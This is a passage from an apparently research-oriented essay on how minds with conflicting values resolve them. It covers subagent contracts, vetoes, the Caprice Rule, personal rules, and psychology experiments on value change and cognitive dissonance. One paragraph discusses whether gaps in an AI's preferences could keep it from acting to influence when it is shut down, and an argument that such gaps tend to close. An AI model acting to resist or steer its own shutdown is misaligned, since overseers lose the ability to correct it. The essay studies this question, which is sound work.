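The committee model can also represent some preferences that depend on context. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston when he has come from Washington, and Boston to New York when he has come from Philadelphia. He treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, so the apparent contradiction disappears. One could describe the pretzel eater in the same way by counting the kitchen and the desk as parts of the options.

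However, this requires every member of the committee to vote on every decision. The pretzel eater's desire is inactive at her desk but prevails in the supermarket, so she can go round in circles where a full committee would stay put. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that real minds don't need unanimity, only the consent of whichever parts are strong enough to block that particular decision. That is closer to how a mind made of heuristics works, but it no longer guarantees that the mind will avoid going round in circles.

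### What the vetoes cost

Soares later changed Wentworth's mind, persuading him that such a committee is wasteful. Wentworth and Lorell explain that vetoes block trades that would each harm one member but would benefit everyone if taken together.

Suppose the pretzel eater cares about her health and about spending time with friends. Using invented numbers, a late party would lower her health by 1 point and improve her friendships by 3. A weekend of training alone would improve her health by 3 points and weaken her friendships by 1.

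| | Health | Friendships |
|---|---|---|
| Late party | −1 | +3 |
| Training weekend | +3 | −1 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If she lets either concern veto a plan, she stays home from the party for her health and from the training for her friendships, and gains nothing. If she decides beforehand to do both, she gains 2 in health and 2 in friendship.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of sharing a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So Wentworth agrees to stop blocking the first move if Lorell stops blocking the second. Together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which a utility function can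 describe. They conclude that a mind with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, by contract or by modifying itself, until it behaves like a single maximizer. They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version.

The contract preserves each concern's goals and leaves each better off by its own standard, but it removes the veto. The woman's concern for health can no longer keep her from a party just because the party is bad for her health. For a robot whose caution blocks dangerous plans, the veto may be the part worth keeping. Thornley had hoped to use gaps in preferences for safety, arguing that an AI with no preference between being shut down early and late would not give anything up to influence which of them happens. Wentworth and Lorell think their argument is bad news for such proposals.

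A contract also preserves values as they stood when the parties signed it. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, a paper about people and the law, Bagchi (2018) argues that binding commitments serve people's older values at the expense of their newer ones, because people keep revising their values and plans. She considers this revision good, but in tension with other moral interests.

### What a contract needs

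The first requirement is foresight. If the woman hears about the party and doesn't know that a training weekend might follow, her health stands to lose 1 and gain nothing. The two concerns must also be based on roughly the same expectations about the future. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents with different beliefs might find no deal that both like, although the agents could then make bets with each other.

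Whether the deal is fair also depends on how often each situation comes up. If there are five parties for every training weekend, a promise to accept everything leaves health at −5 + 3 = −2. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize which parties she goes to. If she goes to two out of five on average, health ends up at −2 + 3 = 1 and friendship at 6 − 1 = 5.

The stakes must be comparable as well. Let health lose a at each party and gain b at each training weekend, and let friendship lose c at each training weekend and gain d at each party. If she goes to parties at rate q and trains at rate r, both concerns benefit when

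rb − qa > 0 and qd − rc > 0

that is, when r/q lies between a/b and d/c. Such a ratio exists only if

ac < bd

so the product of the losses must be smaller than the product of the gains. In the example it is 1 against 9. But if the only training weekend clashes with her best friend's wedding, c might be 100, and no mixture of the two would leave both concerns better off. The test doesn't require anyone to compare a unit of health with a unit of friendship, because each concern's loss is set against its own gain.

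Finally, the agreement needs a means of enforcement. Suppose the party comes first, so that friendship has already gained its 3 at the expense of health. The training weekend can then only be a loss for friendship, so if friendship still carries a veto, the veto will block the weekend. A mind that can edit itself could remove the veto when it makes the agreement, but most people can't change their motives that way.

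Irreversible choices make agreements harder to enforce. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* imagined Wentworth and Lorell slowly dying on a desert island as a rescue boat with room for one approaches. Neither would agree to let the other be saved, and the commenter thought it more likely that one would kill the other. Drawing lots would give each an even chance, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out. A value that faces deletion is in the loser's position, because nothing the mind does afterwards can compensate it.

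Another commenter warned that contracts may take a lot of resources to make, and that rational parties often fail to reach deals that would benefit them both, especially when each has private information. This worry is less serious inside one mind, where shards that share a planner have little private information.

Even when a contract is possible, many different contracts would usually leave both sides better off. Choosing among them is a bargaining problem, like the one over the robot's ten hours.

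### Whether a far-sighted mind has to sign

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had tested only one way of making decisions with incomplete preferences, in which each member considers trades one at a time and blocks those it doesn't like. He proposed another, which he called the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, the agent never follows a sequence of choices if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It picks arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

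The rule forbids the woman to stay at home both weekends, because going to both the party and the training is better for health and for friendship. She avoids the waste without a contract or a ranking of the two values. But the rule also lets her go to the party and skip the training, because no other sequence is as good for friendship, even though this leaves health at −1. Thornley's rule therefore protects the mind as a whole from waste but doesn't protect each of its values, while a contract would do both.

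Wentworth answered that the agent must know which trades are coming, and in real life it usually doesn't. Thornley replied that the rule works with probabilities too. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a training weekend will follow the party. If she plans to accept whatever comes, the expected gain is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 for health and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for friendship, so the rule still forbids refusing everything. If the chance were below one third, the plan would have an expected loss for health, and the rule would let her stay at home. Thornley added that an agent unaware of a better option might miss it, but the loss would then give it no motive to change its preferences.

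Thornley seems right that foresight can achieve much of what Wentworth and Lorell attribute to contracts. He concedes, though, that goal preservation gives an agent a reason to keep its preferences but no reason to keep its gaps. This weakness matters a great deal for reflective stability. If the woman came to prefer the album to the egg, she would pick the album, which she doesn't now think worse. She doesn't have to fill the gap, but her current preferences give her no reason to avoid filling it. Wentworth likewise noticed that the agent in Thornley's examples never actively prefers to stay incomplete. Thornley has suggested training an AI to want to keep its current pattern of preferences, gaps included, but he wouldn't want to rely on this.

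Training could also fill the gaps, whatever the mind prefers. Wentworth and Lorell note that evolution, a designer or the training process might adjust an agent's preferences to account for the future, even if the agent never looks ahead. Thornley accepts this, but thinks designers could deliberately create gaps in the same way.

### Living with the conflict

A fourth position is that a conflict between values can last permanently while the mind finds an orderly way to live with it. The idea draws partly on the work of economist Thomas Schelling. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) recounts his 1978 argument that a person's present and future selves are players in a game, with different preferences and information. For example, the self that buys ice cream differs from the later self that eats it at midnight. One remedy is a commitment device, which takes the choice away from the later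 self, as the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast did.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose books include *Breakdown of Will* (2001), developed an account of how successive selves can cooperate without ropes. He starts from experiments in which people and animals discount future rewards steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A simple formula for this is

value now = A / (1 + kD)

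where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. If value fell by the same fraction every day, someone's preference between two rewards would never reverse merely because both had come closer. With this formula, it can.

In an invented example with k = 1 per day, eating the pretzels is worth 6 at once, and leaving them is worth 10 in better health a day later. The day before, the pretzels are worth 6/2 = 3 and the health is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so she plans to leave them. When the bag is open, the pretzels are worth 6 and the health is worth 10/2 = 5, so she eats. The same thing happens the next day.

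In Ainslie's account, she can escape by treating today's choice as a precedent. If she eats today, she has reason to expect that she will eat tomorrow as well, and so she is really choosing between two series. Over four days they are worth

eating: 6 + 6/2 + 6/3 + 6/4 = 12.5

leaving: 10/2 + 10/3 + 10/4 + 10/5 ≈ 12.8

Now she leaves the pretzels, even with the bag open. Over three days, eating them would have totaled 11 and leaving them about 10.8, so she would have eaten them. The more future choices she sees as depending on this one, the stronger her reason to hold out. Ainslie calls such a policy a personal rule and compares it to cooperation between parties who will meet repeatedly. Each self keeps the rule because breaking it would lead later selves to break it too.

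A rule can therefore be stable while the conflict remains. She wants the pretzels as much as ever, and considered alone, today's bag would still win by 6 to 5. She keeps the rule because each self sees that it would lose more by breaking it. The rule therefore enforces itself, which a contract between her health and her friendships did not. But it can collapse if she has already broken it several times, because she no longer believes that restraint today will lead to restraint tomorrow, and only today's bag is at stake. She may also look for an exception that won't count as a precedent, such as a birthday, which is why Ainslie thinks people do better with clear lines like "never" than with vague ones like "not too often". The drawback is rigidity, since a person who fears setting a precedent may refuse the pretzels even on the hot run when she needs the salt.

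Turner's handshake would end in one utility function, and Ngo's systematization in one simpler value. Under Ainslie's personal rule, both motives remain and keep bargaining, but only while neither can eliminate the other. His account therefore describes people better than it describes a mind that can rewrite itself, unless something else stops that mind from rewriting itself that way.

### How strong the pressure is

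When inconsistency makes a mind lose things it wants, the mind has a reason to change. That reason is strongest when the losses are large, frequent and visible to the mind, and when changing is easy. A trading system that traded in circles all day would soon have to change or go out of business, but the pretzel eater could lose $3 a week for the rest of her life. Gaps between values give a mind less reason to change than circles do, because a mind with foresight can avoid the losses without closing the gaps.

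The pressure to become consistent also does not favour particular values. The woman could stop losing $3 a week by giving up pretzels, by giving up her objection to them, or by walking down a different aisle. A theory that predicts which values survive must therefore account for both the loss from conflict and what the mind finds easiest to change. What is easiest to change varies with the mind's strongest motives, its ability to change itself, and the order in which it faces its choices.

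An experiment could directly measure how strongly losses push a mind toward consistency. Researchers would find two concerns that lead a mind to make conflicting choices, then give it many choices in which the conflict makes it lose something it wants. They would vary the size of the loss and include a comparison group that loses nothing. If losses drive consistency, the minds that lose more should become more consistent. GPT-4's willingness to remove circular preferences about Dominion cards doesn't show this, because it had lost nothing by having them and the researchers had asked it whether to remove them.

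The researchers would also have to check whether the mind had changed its values or only learned to avoid the losses that inconsistency causes. They could test this with a small bonus, such as Thornley's dollar. Before the experiment, adding the bonus to either option doesn't change what the mind chooses. Afterwards, the researchers would offer the same two options in a setting where inconsistency causes no losses, and add the bonus again. If the bonus now decides the choice, or the mind reliably picks one option despite it, the mind has filled the gap in its preferences. If the bonus still makes no difference, the mind has only learned to avoid the losses.

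## What happens to people's values when they examine them

A mind can reflect on its values even when inconsistency isn't making it lose anything. At her desk, the pretzel eater may ask herself how much her health matters, and her answer may differ from the one she would have given an hour earlier. Psychologists can test whether this happens by asking people how important a value is, having them examine it, and asking again.

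These psychologists use "value" in a narrower sense. In the Opinion Science interview *Values with Greg Maio*, the psychologist Gregory Maio defines values as abstract ideals that people think could be important guiding principles in their lives. Equality, wealth and national security fit this definition, but a desire for pretzels doesn't.

### Ten values in a circle

Most of the recent experiments use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He identified ten basic values and arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes how the values form four groups.

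| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | Openness to change |

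The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Researchers have found much the same circle in many cultures, although people differ widely in how important they consider each value.

Someone can care about both benevolence and power, but the two conflict when, for instance, she could win a promotion by undermining a friend. According to the theory, acting on one value inhibits the opposite value.

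Researchers measure values by asking people to rate or rank them. A person can raise every rating at once, but moving one value up a ranking pushes others down. For example, if someone ranking 18 values moves equality up five places, other values must move down a total of five places.

### How stable adult values are

A group's average rating of a value such as security can stay the same while individuals change, because one person's increase can offset another's decrease. To detect such changes, researchers correlate people's scores at two times. The correlation is high if those who rated security higher than their peers still do so later, even if everyone's rating has risen.

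Russo and colleagues report that values change most in adolescence. The changes are smaller from young adulthood onward, and stability is moderate to high. They suggest that people are usually satisfied with their values and so don't want to change them. People also tend to remember events that fit their values and to reinterpret those that don't.

Large events can still change adults' values. In four longitudinal studies, people who had been through more life-changing events showed more change in their values, and age made little difference once the researchers accounted for those events. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and opposed ones to fall, as Schwartz's circular model of values predicts.

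In *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch (2024) surveyed 1,328 German students who were working through their own real decisions, at four points between January 2019 and January 2022. In the second lockdown, students on average gave more priority to intellectual fulfilment and nature, and less to family and partners. Most average priorities later returned to about their earlier levels, though freedom and independence stayed higher. Because the researchers surveyed different students each time, they couldn't tell whether individuals' priorities also returned to their earlier levels.

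They also describe studies that followed the same people over time. In Poland, adults gave more priority to security and caring two weeks into the first lockdown than nine months before it, but after four weeks these values were back near their initial level. In Italy, the averages for Schwartz's four groups of values did not change between the summer and November of 2020, but individuals differed significantly in how much they changed. Values returned to their original levels at some point between eleven days and five months after the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center.

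An adult's values often return to their usual level after a change, so an experiment that finds a change an hour after people examine a value can't show that the change will last.

### Asking people for their reasons

In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that almost everyone shared and hardly anyone had questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth every day. He found that people agreed strongly with these truisms but often couldn't justify them, and that a paragraph or two of opposing argument could change their minds. Maio doubted that values would be so fragile, because people are passionately attached to them, but he had also noticed that people who defend a policy by appealing to equality can rarely say why equality matters.

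In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested whether values are truisms. Students rated how important several self-transcendence values were to them. Some then wrote their reasons for considering these values important or unimportant, while a control group wrote reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. Both groups then rated the values again. The three experiments had 77, 138 and 144 participants, about three quarters of them women.

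In the first experiment, analysing their reasons for their values caused participants to change how they rated those values. Maio and Olson had predicted this because they thought people had few such reasons ready. Someone who already knows why she values helpfulness should learn little from writing it down. The second experiment tested this explanation by giving some participants supporting reasons. Their ratings did not change when they analysed their own reasons, but the other participants' ratings did. In the third experiment, the effect held across a range of personality differences.

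Russo and colleagues describe the change as an increase in the importance of self-transcendence values, but they give no effect sizes for these experiments. The increase could have happened because people looked for reasons to value helpfulness and found mostly what their culture says in its favour, or because they wanted to look good to the experimenter.

The third experiment also compared the ratings with participants' attitudes on related subjects. High self-monitors are people who adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation. After they analysed their reasons, their new ratings predicted these attitudes less well than their original ratings had. If the exercise had helped them discover what they already valued, the new ratings should have predicted the attitudes at least as well. For everyone else, the exercise did not make the ratings less predictive.

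Looking for reasons can mislead people about simpler preferences too. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues had people evaluate two types of posters and choose one to take home. Those who first thought about their reasons chose a different type from the control group, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues think people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words and sound like plausible reasons. Wei Dai gave a similar explanation for why people simplify their morals. A preference among posters isn't a value in Maio's sense, but the experiment shows that people can examine a preference and end up with a choice they like less.

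### Practice at defending a value

If people's values are fragile because they have never had to defend them, practice should make those values harder to change. McGuire compared this to inoculation, in which a weak dose of a disease prepares the body for a stronger one.

In the first experiment in *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003), some of the 75 students wrote a defence of equality, either by giving reasons for it or by responding to arguments against it. All of them then read an essay attacking equality. Students who had written a defence were less persuaded than those who hadn't. Russo and colleagues put the difference at 0.57 standard deviations, a medium effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average student who had written a defence would rate equality higher than about 72 percent of those who hadn't.

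A second experiment, with 70 students, compared writing with reading. Some participants read 20 reasons supporting or opposing equality, some wrote their own defence, and some did both. Reading and writing each helped participants resist the essay, and doing both helped most. Across the two experiments, people who had practised produced more counterarguments when they read the essay, and these counterarguments explained why equality remained important to them.

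The attack could have a large effect on people who hadn't practised. Maio recalled in the interview that an essay of a couple of pages had moved ratings of equality by something like 30 to 50 percent of the scale, though he couldn't remember the exact numbers. He had expected a slight shift at most.

People can doubt a value without caring less about it. In one of several experiments that Russo and colleagues describe, Blankenship and Wegener asked 57 students to recall a time when they had felt either confident or doubtful about the value of freedom. Those who recalled doubt became less confident in their view of freedom, but they viewed it no less favourably. Other students, who read messages attacking equality, became both less confident in their view of it and less favourable towards it.

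These results suggest that self-reflection could make a mind more stable, because a value that its owner has already examined and defended is harder for the next argument to dislodge. In *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, McLellan (1974) scored how 300 students at Michigan State University reasoned about moral dilemmas, using a scale developed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Consistent with this idea, the students with the most developed reasoning had the most stable rankings of values. This is only a correlation, and practised reasoners may have been more settled to begin with. Rehearsing the reasons for a value also protects it whatever the value is. Bernard and colleagues used equality, but someone could presumably rehearse reasons for wanting power just as well.

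### Rokeach's freedom and equality experiments

Maio and Olson asked people to examine one kind of value at a time. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach instead showed people that their values might conflict with how they saw themselves. Rokeach believed that many people live with such inconsistencies for years without noticing them. In his theory, people change because they are dissatisfied with themselves, whereas cognitive dissonance theory attributes change to a contradiction between two beliefs.

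McLellan describes the procedure that Rokeach used with students at Michigan State.

1. Each student ranked 18 values, including freedom and equality, by their importance to him.
2. He guessed how Michigan State students in general would rank them.
3. He saw the actual average from 298 students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter commented that students seemed much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's.
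4. He compared this ranking with his own and stated whether he sympathized with the civil rights movement.
5. He saw a second table, in which opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low and active supporters ranked it above freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents cared a great deal about their own freedom and were indifferent to everyone else's.
6. He compared his own ranking again, and finally marked whether he was satisfied with where he had placed each value.

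A control group only ranked the values. Rokeach tested both groups again after 3 weeks, 3 to 5 months, and 15 to 17 months. On average, the students who went through the procedure generally ranked both freedom and equality higher than before, while the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, their attitudes on race had also moved further towards equality than the control group's, and more of them went on to do things such as join the NAACP, a civil rights organization.

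The changes in the students' values lasted more than a year, so they were probably more than a momentary shift in how people answer a questionnaire. But Rokeach's control group received no message, so his experiment couldn't show whether self-examination or the experimenter's commentary had caused the changes.

McLellan tried to separate the two. He divided the procedure into three kinds of information: the student's own ranking, other students' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation. One group received all three, three groups each went without one, and a control group received none. Four weeks later, neither the group without peers' rankings nor the group without the interpretation had significantly changed its rankings of freedom or equality. The student's own ranking seemed unnecessary. In an earlier experiment, Rokeach and McLellan had changed both values without asking students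 for their own rankings.

McLellan concluded that suggestion or persuasion alone doesn't easily produce such changes. He thought that students find it so hard to rank abstract words that they don't trust their own rankings, and that seeing their peers' choices convinces them the words mean something. The interpretation then makes them face the uncomfortable comparison.

His results may also show more about how people respond to moral criticism than about what they conclude by themselves. The students who received no interpretation had seen their own ranking next to everyone else's, so they had what they needed to notice an inconsistency, but they didn't change. The others changed only after an authority suggested that such a ranking was selfish and they saw evidence about their peers.

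A further replication supports this explanation. The experimenter replaced civil rights with labour unions and freedom with happiness in the message, and told students about real differences in how supporters and opponents of unions had ranked happiness and equality. This group did not differ from the control group on any measure. For a second group, the experimenter replaced only freedom, and these students still ranked equality higher six weeks later. This suggests that pointing out an inconsistency is not enough to change people's values. Mentioning civil rights may have mattered because it made the students feel selfish.

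McLellan thought that the procedure could only move values in the direction that a person's self-image already favoured. He assumed that most students saw themselves as fair-minded, but neither he nor Rokeach measured this. A later experiment casts doubt on McLellan's view. In 2009, Maio, Cheung and two colleagues randomly assigned 175 students to a control group or one of four experimental groups. Each experimental group saw an invented ranking in which their peers favoured one of Schwartz's four sets of values. These students compared the ranking with their own, read a short essay praising the favoured values, and wrote about why their peers might hold them. Overall, those values became more important to the students and the opposing values became less important.

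Maio, Cheung and their colleagues randomly assigned students to see peers favouring either power and achievement or helpfulness. The two groups should have started with much the same values, yet their values moved in opposite directions, so the students can't all have been uncovering priorities they already had.

### Ratings move easily

Russo and colleagues searched for experiments that tried to change values as Schwartz's theory defines them, and found 25, reported in 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. These don't include Rokeach's work, which preceded the theory. Almost all of the 25 experiments reported a significant change, usually small or medium.

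The experiments have serious limits. Most participants were female undergraduates in a laboratory, and they reported their own values. Seven experiments didn't measure values beforehand. Journals also publish failed experiments less often, so the true success rate is probably lower than the published one. More than half of the experiments aimed only to strengthen self-transcendence values, which people may claim to hold because others approve of them.

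Only two of the articles tested whether a change lasted for weeks or months. In one, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv gave Israeli students a half-hour exercise about kindness. The students read evidence that caring about others has benefits, checked off helpful things they had done, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. A control group did similar tasks about personality. In an experiment with 36 students, self-transcendence values rose by 0.53 standard deviations. In another, with 58 students, the effect was 0.43 standard deviations after four weeks.

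In the other article, Hirose asked people in Japan to imagine achieving each of their values and rate the pleasure they would feel. Afterward, they rated their values as more important. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese politics at the time may have reinforced the last two.

People's ratings of their values also change when nobody asks them to examine those values. Ye and Ng showed ten pictures to 179 students in China, many of whom identified with both Chinese and Western culture. Western pictures raised the students' ratings of openness to change and self-enhancement by 0.40 standard deviations, and Chinese pictures raised their ratings of self-transcendence and conservation by 0.43. In other experiments, people rated benevolence higher after thinking about their own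 death, or after remembering how a parent had comforted them. Since a few pictures can have nearly as much effect as half an hour of reading and writing about kindness, a changed rating is weak evidence that someone has reached a new value through reflection.

The psychologists Bardi and Goodwin explain both kinds of change with a two-route model. On the automatic route, something in a person's surroundings brings a value to mind. On the effortful route, the person consciously reconsiders her priorities. Either can change a rating briefly. For the change to last, the cue or the reconsideration usually has to recur, although one major event can be enough.

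The automatic route resembles the way a mind made of heuristics responds to its surroundings. Howes and Gifford tested whether people's values depend on context by giving them a scenario in which protecting the environment conflicted with making money, and varying details such as how soon the harm or profit would come. The importance most people gave to each value changed with the scenario, but the ratings of people who considered the two values equally important stayed the same.

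### Seeing oneself as several selves

Ngo expects that a mind examining its values will look for simpler ones that cover them all. People can also examine themselves in a way that makes them notice how varied they are. *The multiple self and psychological openness* (Suszek, Kopera and Jakubczyk, 2025) distinguishes two ways people think about themselves. In the unitary mode, someone sees herself as having a stable core that is the same in every situation. In the multiple mode, she recognizes several sides of herself, which appear in different situations and may contradict one another.

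Suszek and colleagues ran five experiments with 989 participants, leading some to think of themselves in the unitary mode and others in the multiple mode. In the two experiments that measured the range of values people considered important, with 212 and 230 participants, the range was wider in the multiple mode. The experiments also measured forms of openness, such as openness to change. Effects across all five were between 0.31 and 0.44 standard deviations.

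These results count against the idea that self-reflection always simplifies values. Suszek and colleagues think people enter the multiple mode most often when they face an internal conflict, hear what others think of their personality, or reflect intensively on themselves, as they might in psychotherapy. If so, reflection that makes someone notice a conflict between two values may also make her more willing to keep both.

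The study compared the two modes with each other, however, so the difference could arise partly because thinking of oneself as unified narrows people's values. Participants can also rate health, adventure and family all as very important on a questionnaire without having to choose among them. A better test would check whether the wider range of values lasted when they had to make that choice.

### Revealed, created or briefly shifted

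A changed rating has three possible explanations. The person may have discovered that she had always cared about the value less, or more, than she thought. She may have created a new commitment by giving herself reasons she didn't have before. Or her values may be the same, and she may just be answering differently for a while.

Discovery has the weakest evidence. It would explain why people who already had reasons available didn't change in Maio and Olson's second experiment, but so would the other two readings, since those people had less need to invent reasons and more to keep their values steady. Discovery can't explain why students randomly assigned to different fictional peers moved towards opposite values.

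Bernard and colleagues' experiments better fit the reading that people create reasons when they examine their values. Their participants wrote arguments that many had probably never formulated before, then used them to resist an attack. Values returned to earlier levels after a shock, which supports the third reading, as does the effect of a few pictures. Rokeach's results don't support it, because his students still ranked freedom and equality higher more than a year later. Probably all three processes occur, brief shifts are the most common, and lasting change requires repetition or something that matters to a person's view of herself.

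The evidence only partly supports Soares's claim that small differences in reflection can produce large differences in values. Small prompts do move people's ratings, sometimes in opposite directions, but the changes are mostly modest and values often return to where they were. Brief shifts have time to fade because people can't edit themselves. A mind that could make its new priorities permanent within an hour might do so before the shift faded.

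Nearly all of these experiments measure the first of the four kinds of stability, a person's stated ranking. Maio and Olson, Bernard and colleagues, Hannes and colleagues, and Suszek and colleagues relied on what people said was important to them. Rokeach also observed behaviour, as did Arieli and her colleagues. *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (2001) found that people who contemplated their reasons for valuing equality then acted in a more egalitarian way. Rokeach came closest to measuring endorsement when he asked students whether they were satisfied with their rankings. Nobody properly tested carry-over, which would require having people examine a value and then seeing how it guided them in a new situation. Howes and Gifford varied the situation but didn't have people examine a value first.

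A better experiment could distinguish the three readings. All participants would consider the case for equality and the case against it, with a randomly chosen half starting with the case for and the other half with the case against. The researchers would measure how important equality is to them beforehand, straight afterwards and a year later. The invented numbers below, on a scale from 0 to 100 with a starting average of 60, show the kind of results each reading would predict.

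| What examination does | For first: straight after | Against first: straight after | For first: a year later | Against first: a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a value | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Creates a value | 75 | 55 | 75 | 55 |
| Shifts answers briefly | 75 | 55 | 60 | 60 |

The first row would not be conclusive, because both groups might reach 70 after absorbing the same arguments from their culture, even if they had not cared about equality that much all along. So the researchers would also need a record of choices participants made before the experiment, such as how they divided money among strangers. The new ratings should match those earlier choices better than the old ratings did if examination reveals a value, but should match only later choices if it creates one.

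Researchers could also measure endorsement directly. At the end of these experiments, they usually explain to participants what the study was for. They could then show each person her old and new ratings, tell her what probably caused the difference, and ask which set of priorities she would rather live by.

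## Whether resolving inner conflict changes what people do

A person can decide which priorities she wants to live by and still not follow them, like the pretzel eater who disowns her craving but keeps eating. If reflection usually ended this way, it would change the values a mind professes without changing its heuristics. Some of Rokeach's students did act on their new rankings, but most experiments on values measure only how people rate them, not how people then behave.

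### Thinking more and acting less

When inner conflict goes unresolved, people seem to think more and act less. Robert Emmons and Laura King's *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988) reports two studies in which 88 undergraduates each listed 15 things they were typically trying to do. They rated how much these strivings conflicted with one another and how ambivalent they felt about each. In diaries and reports made at moments during the day, students with more conflict and ambivalence described worse moods and more physical symptoms. In the second study, students spent more time thinking about the strivings that conflicted but were less likely to act on them.

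Emmons and King's paper includes a pair of strivings that no timetable could reconcile, which were to keep relationships on a 50-50 basis and to dominate, control and manipulate people. Other goals conflict only because they compete for time and energy, as for the students in *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing* who want good grades, new friends and a part-time job. Turner made the same distinction between shards that oppose each other and shards that compete for materials. Goals can also help each other. Riediger (2007), in *Interference and facilitation among personal goals*, describes a woman at a New Year's party whose list of goals includes losing ten pounds, exercising three times a week, writing a really good dissertation and seeing more of her friends. Exercising helps her lose weight but takes time from the dissertation, so a single score for how much her goals conflict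 would miss how they help each other.

Goal progress theory, by the psychologists Leonard Martin and Abraham Tesser, offers a reason why people think so much about their inner conflicts. As *Experimental induction of state rumination* summarizes it, a lack of progress towards a goal tends to trigger rumination, which lasts until the person makes progress again or moves away from the goal. A conflict between goals blocks progress on at least one of them, so it could keep prompting the self-reflection that might resolve it. But the rumination would also stop if the person gave up one of the goals, even if she had better reason to drop the other.

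*Goal conflict and psychological well-being* (Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal, 2017) pooled the later studies and also found that people with more goal conflict generally had more distress and lower well-being. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017) reviewed thirty years of these studies and found that they are hard to compare because researchers used different methods and even different names for goal conflict. Most of this evidence is also correlational. Unhappy people may notice more conflicts, and someone who has put off a task for weeks may come to think that it conflicts with another goal. So it doesn't follow that resolving her conflicts would lead a person to act.

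People who act on their values may have fewer conflicts to resolve. *Effects of trait self control on affective well being and life satisfaction* (Hofmann and Luhmann, 2014) reports three studies linking self-control to happiness. People with more self-control felt less conflict and distress when they experienced a desire, and the third study suggested that they were happier partly because they avoided frequent conflicts.

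### Writing in favour of what one opposes

Someone whose actions contradict her values can also remove the contradiction by changing her values. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes Paul, who denounces cruelty to animals at dinner while eating a steak. He could give up steak or persuade himself that "ethical meat" doesn't harm animals. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it uncomfortable to hold two related thoughts that are inconsistent, and they look for ways to relieve the discomfort. If they usually do this by changing their beliefs rather than their behavior, their habits will shape the values they profess.

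In the classic 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who got $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, while someone who lied for $1 can feel more consistent by deciding that the task wasn't so dull.

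Later experimenters varied students' freedom to refuse instead of their pay. They had students write an essay supporting something most of them opposed, such as higher tuition fees, and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. Students who felt free to refuse couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so their attitudes should have shifted further toward the essay's position. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found this with an essay in favour of banning alcohol on campus. With ten students in each of three groups, the effect was 2.40 standard deviations, several times larger than is typical in social psychology.

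Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, based a much larger test on this experiment, recruiting 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At almost all of the laboratories, students gave their opinion of an unpopular policy, usually a rise in tuition fees, at least a week before the main session. In that session they had up to five minutes to write their arguments, supposedly for a university committee. One group wrote in favour of the policy after a reminder that they could refuse. The experimenter simply told a second group to write in favour. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the committee to look into.

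| | Free to refuse, wrote in favour | Told to write in favour | Free to refuse, wrote about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Being free to refuse made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The difference in support between the first two groups was −0.03 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Writing in favour did affect attitudes, and students who did so freely ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than those who wrote about other policies.

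The effect was small in absolute terms too. Support also rose by 0.47 in the third group, so the essay itself accounts for about 0.53 of the 1.00-point rise on a nine-point scale. After arguing for higher fees, the average student was still firmly against them, at 2.60 where the midpoint is 5. Most of the inconsistency between what these students had written and what they thought remained, and they seem to have tolerated it.

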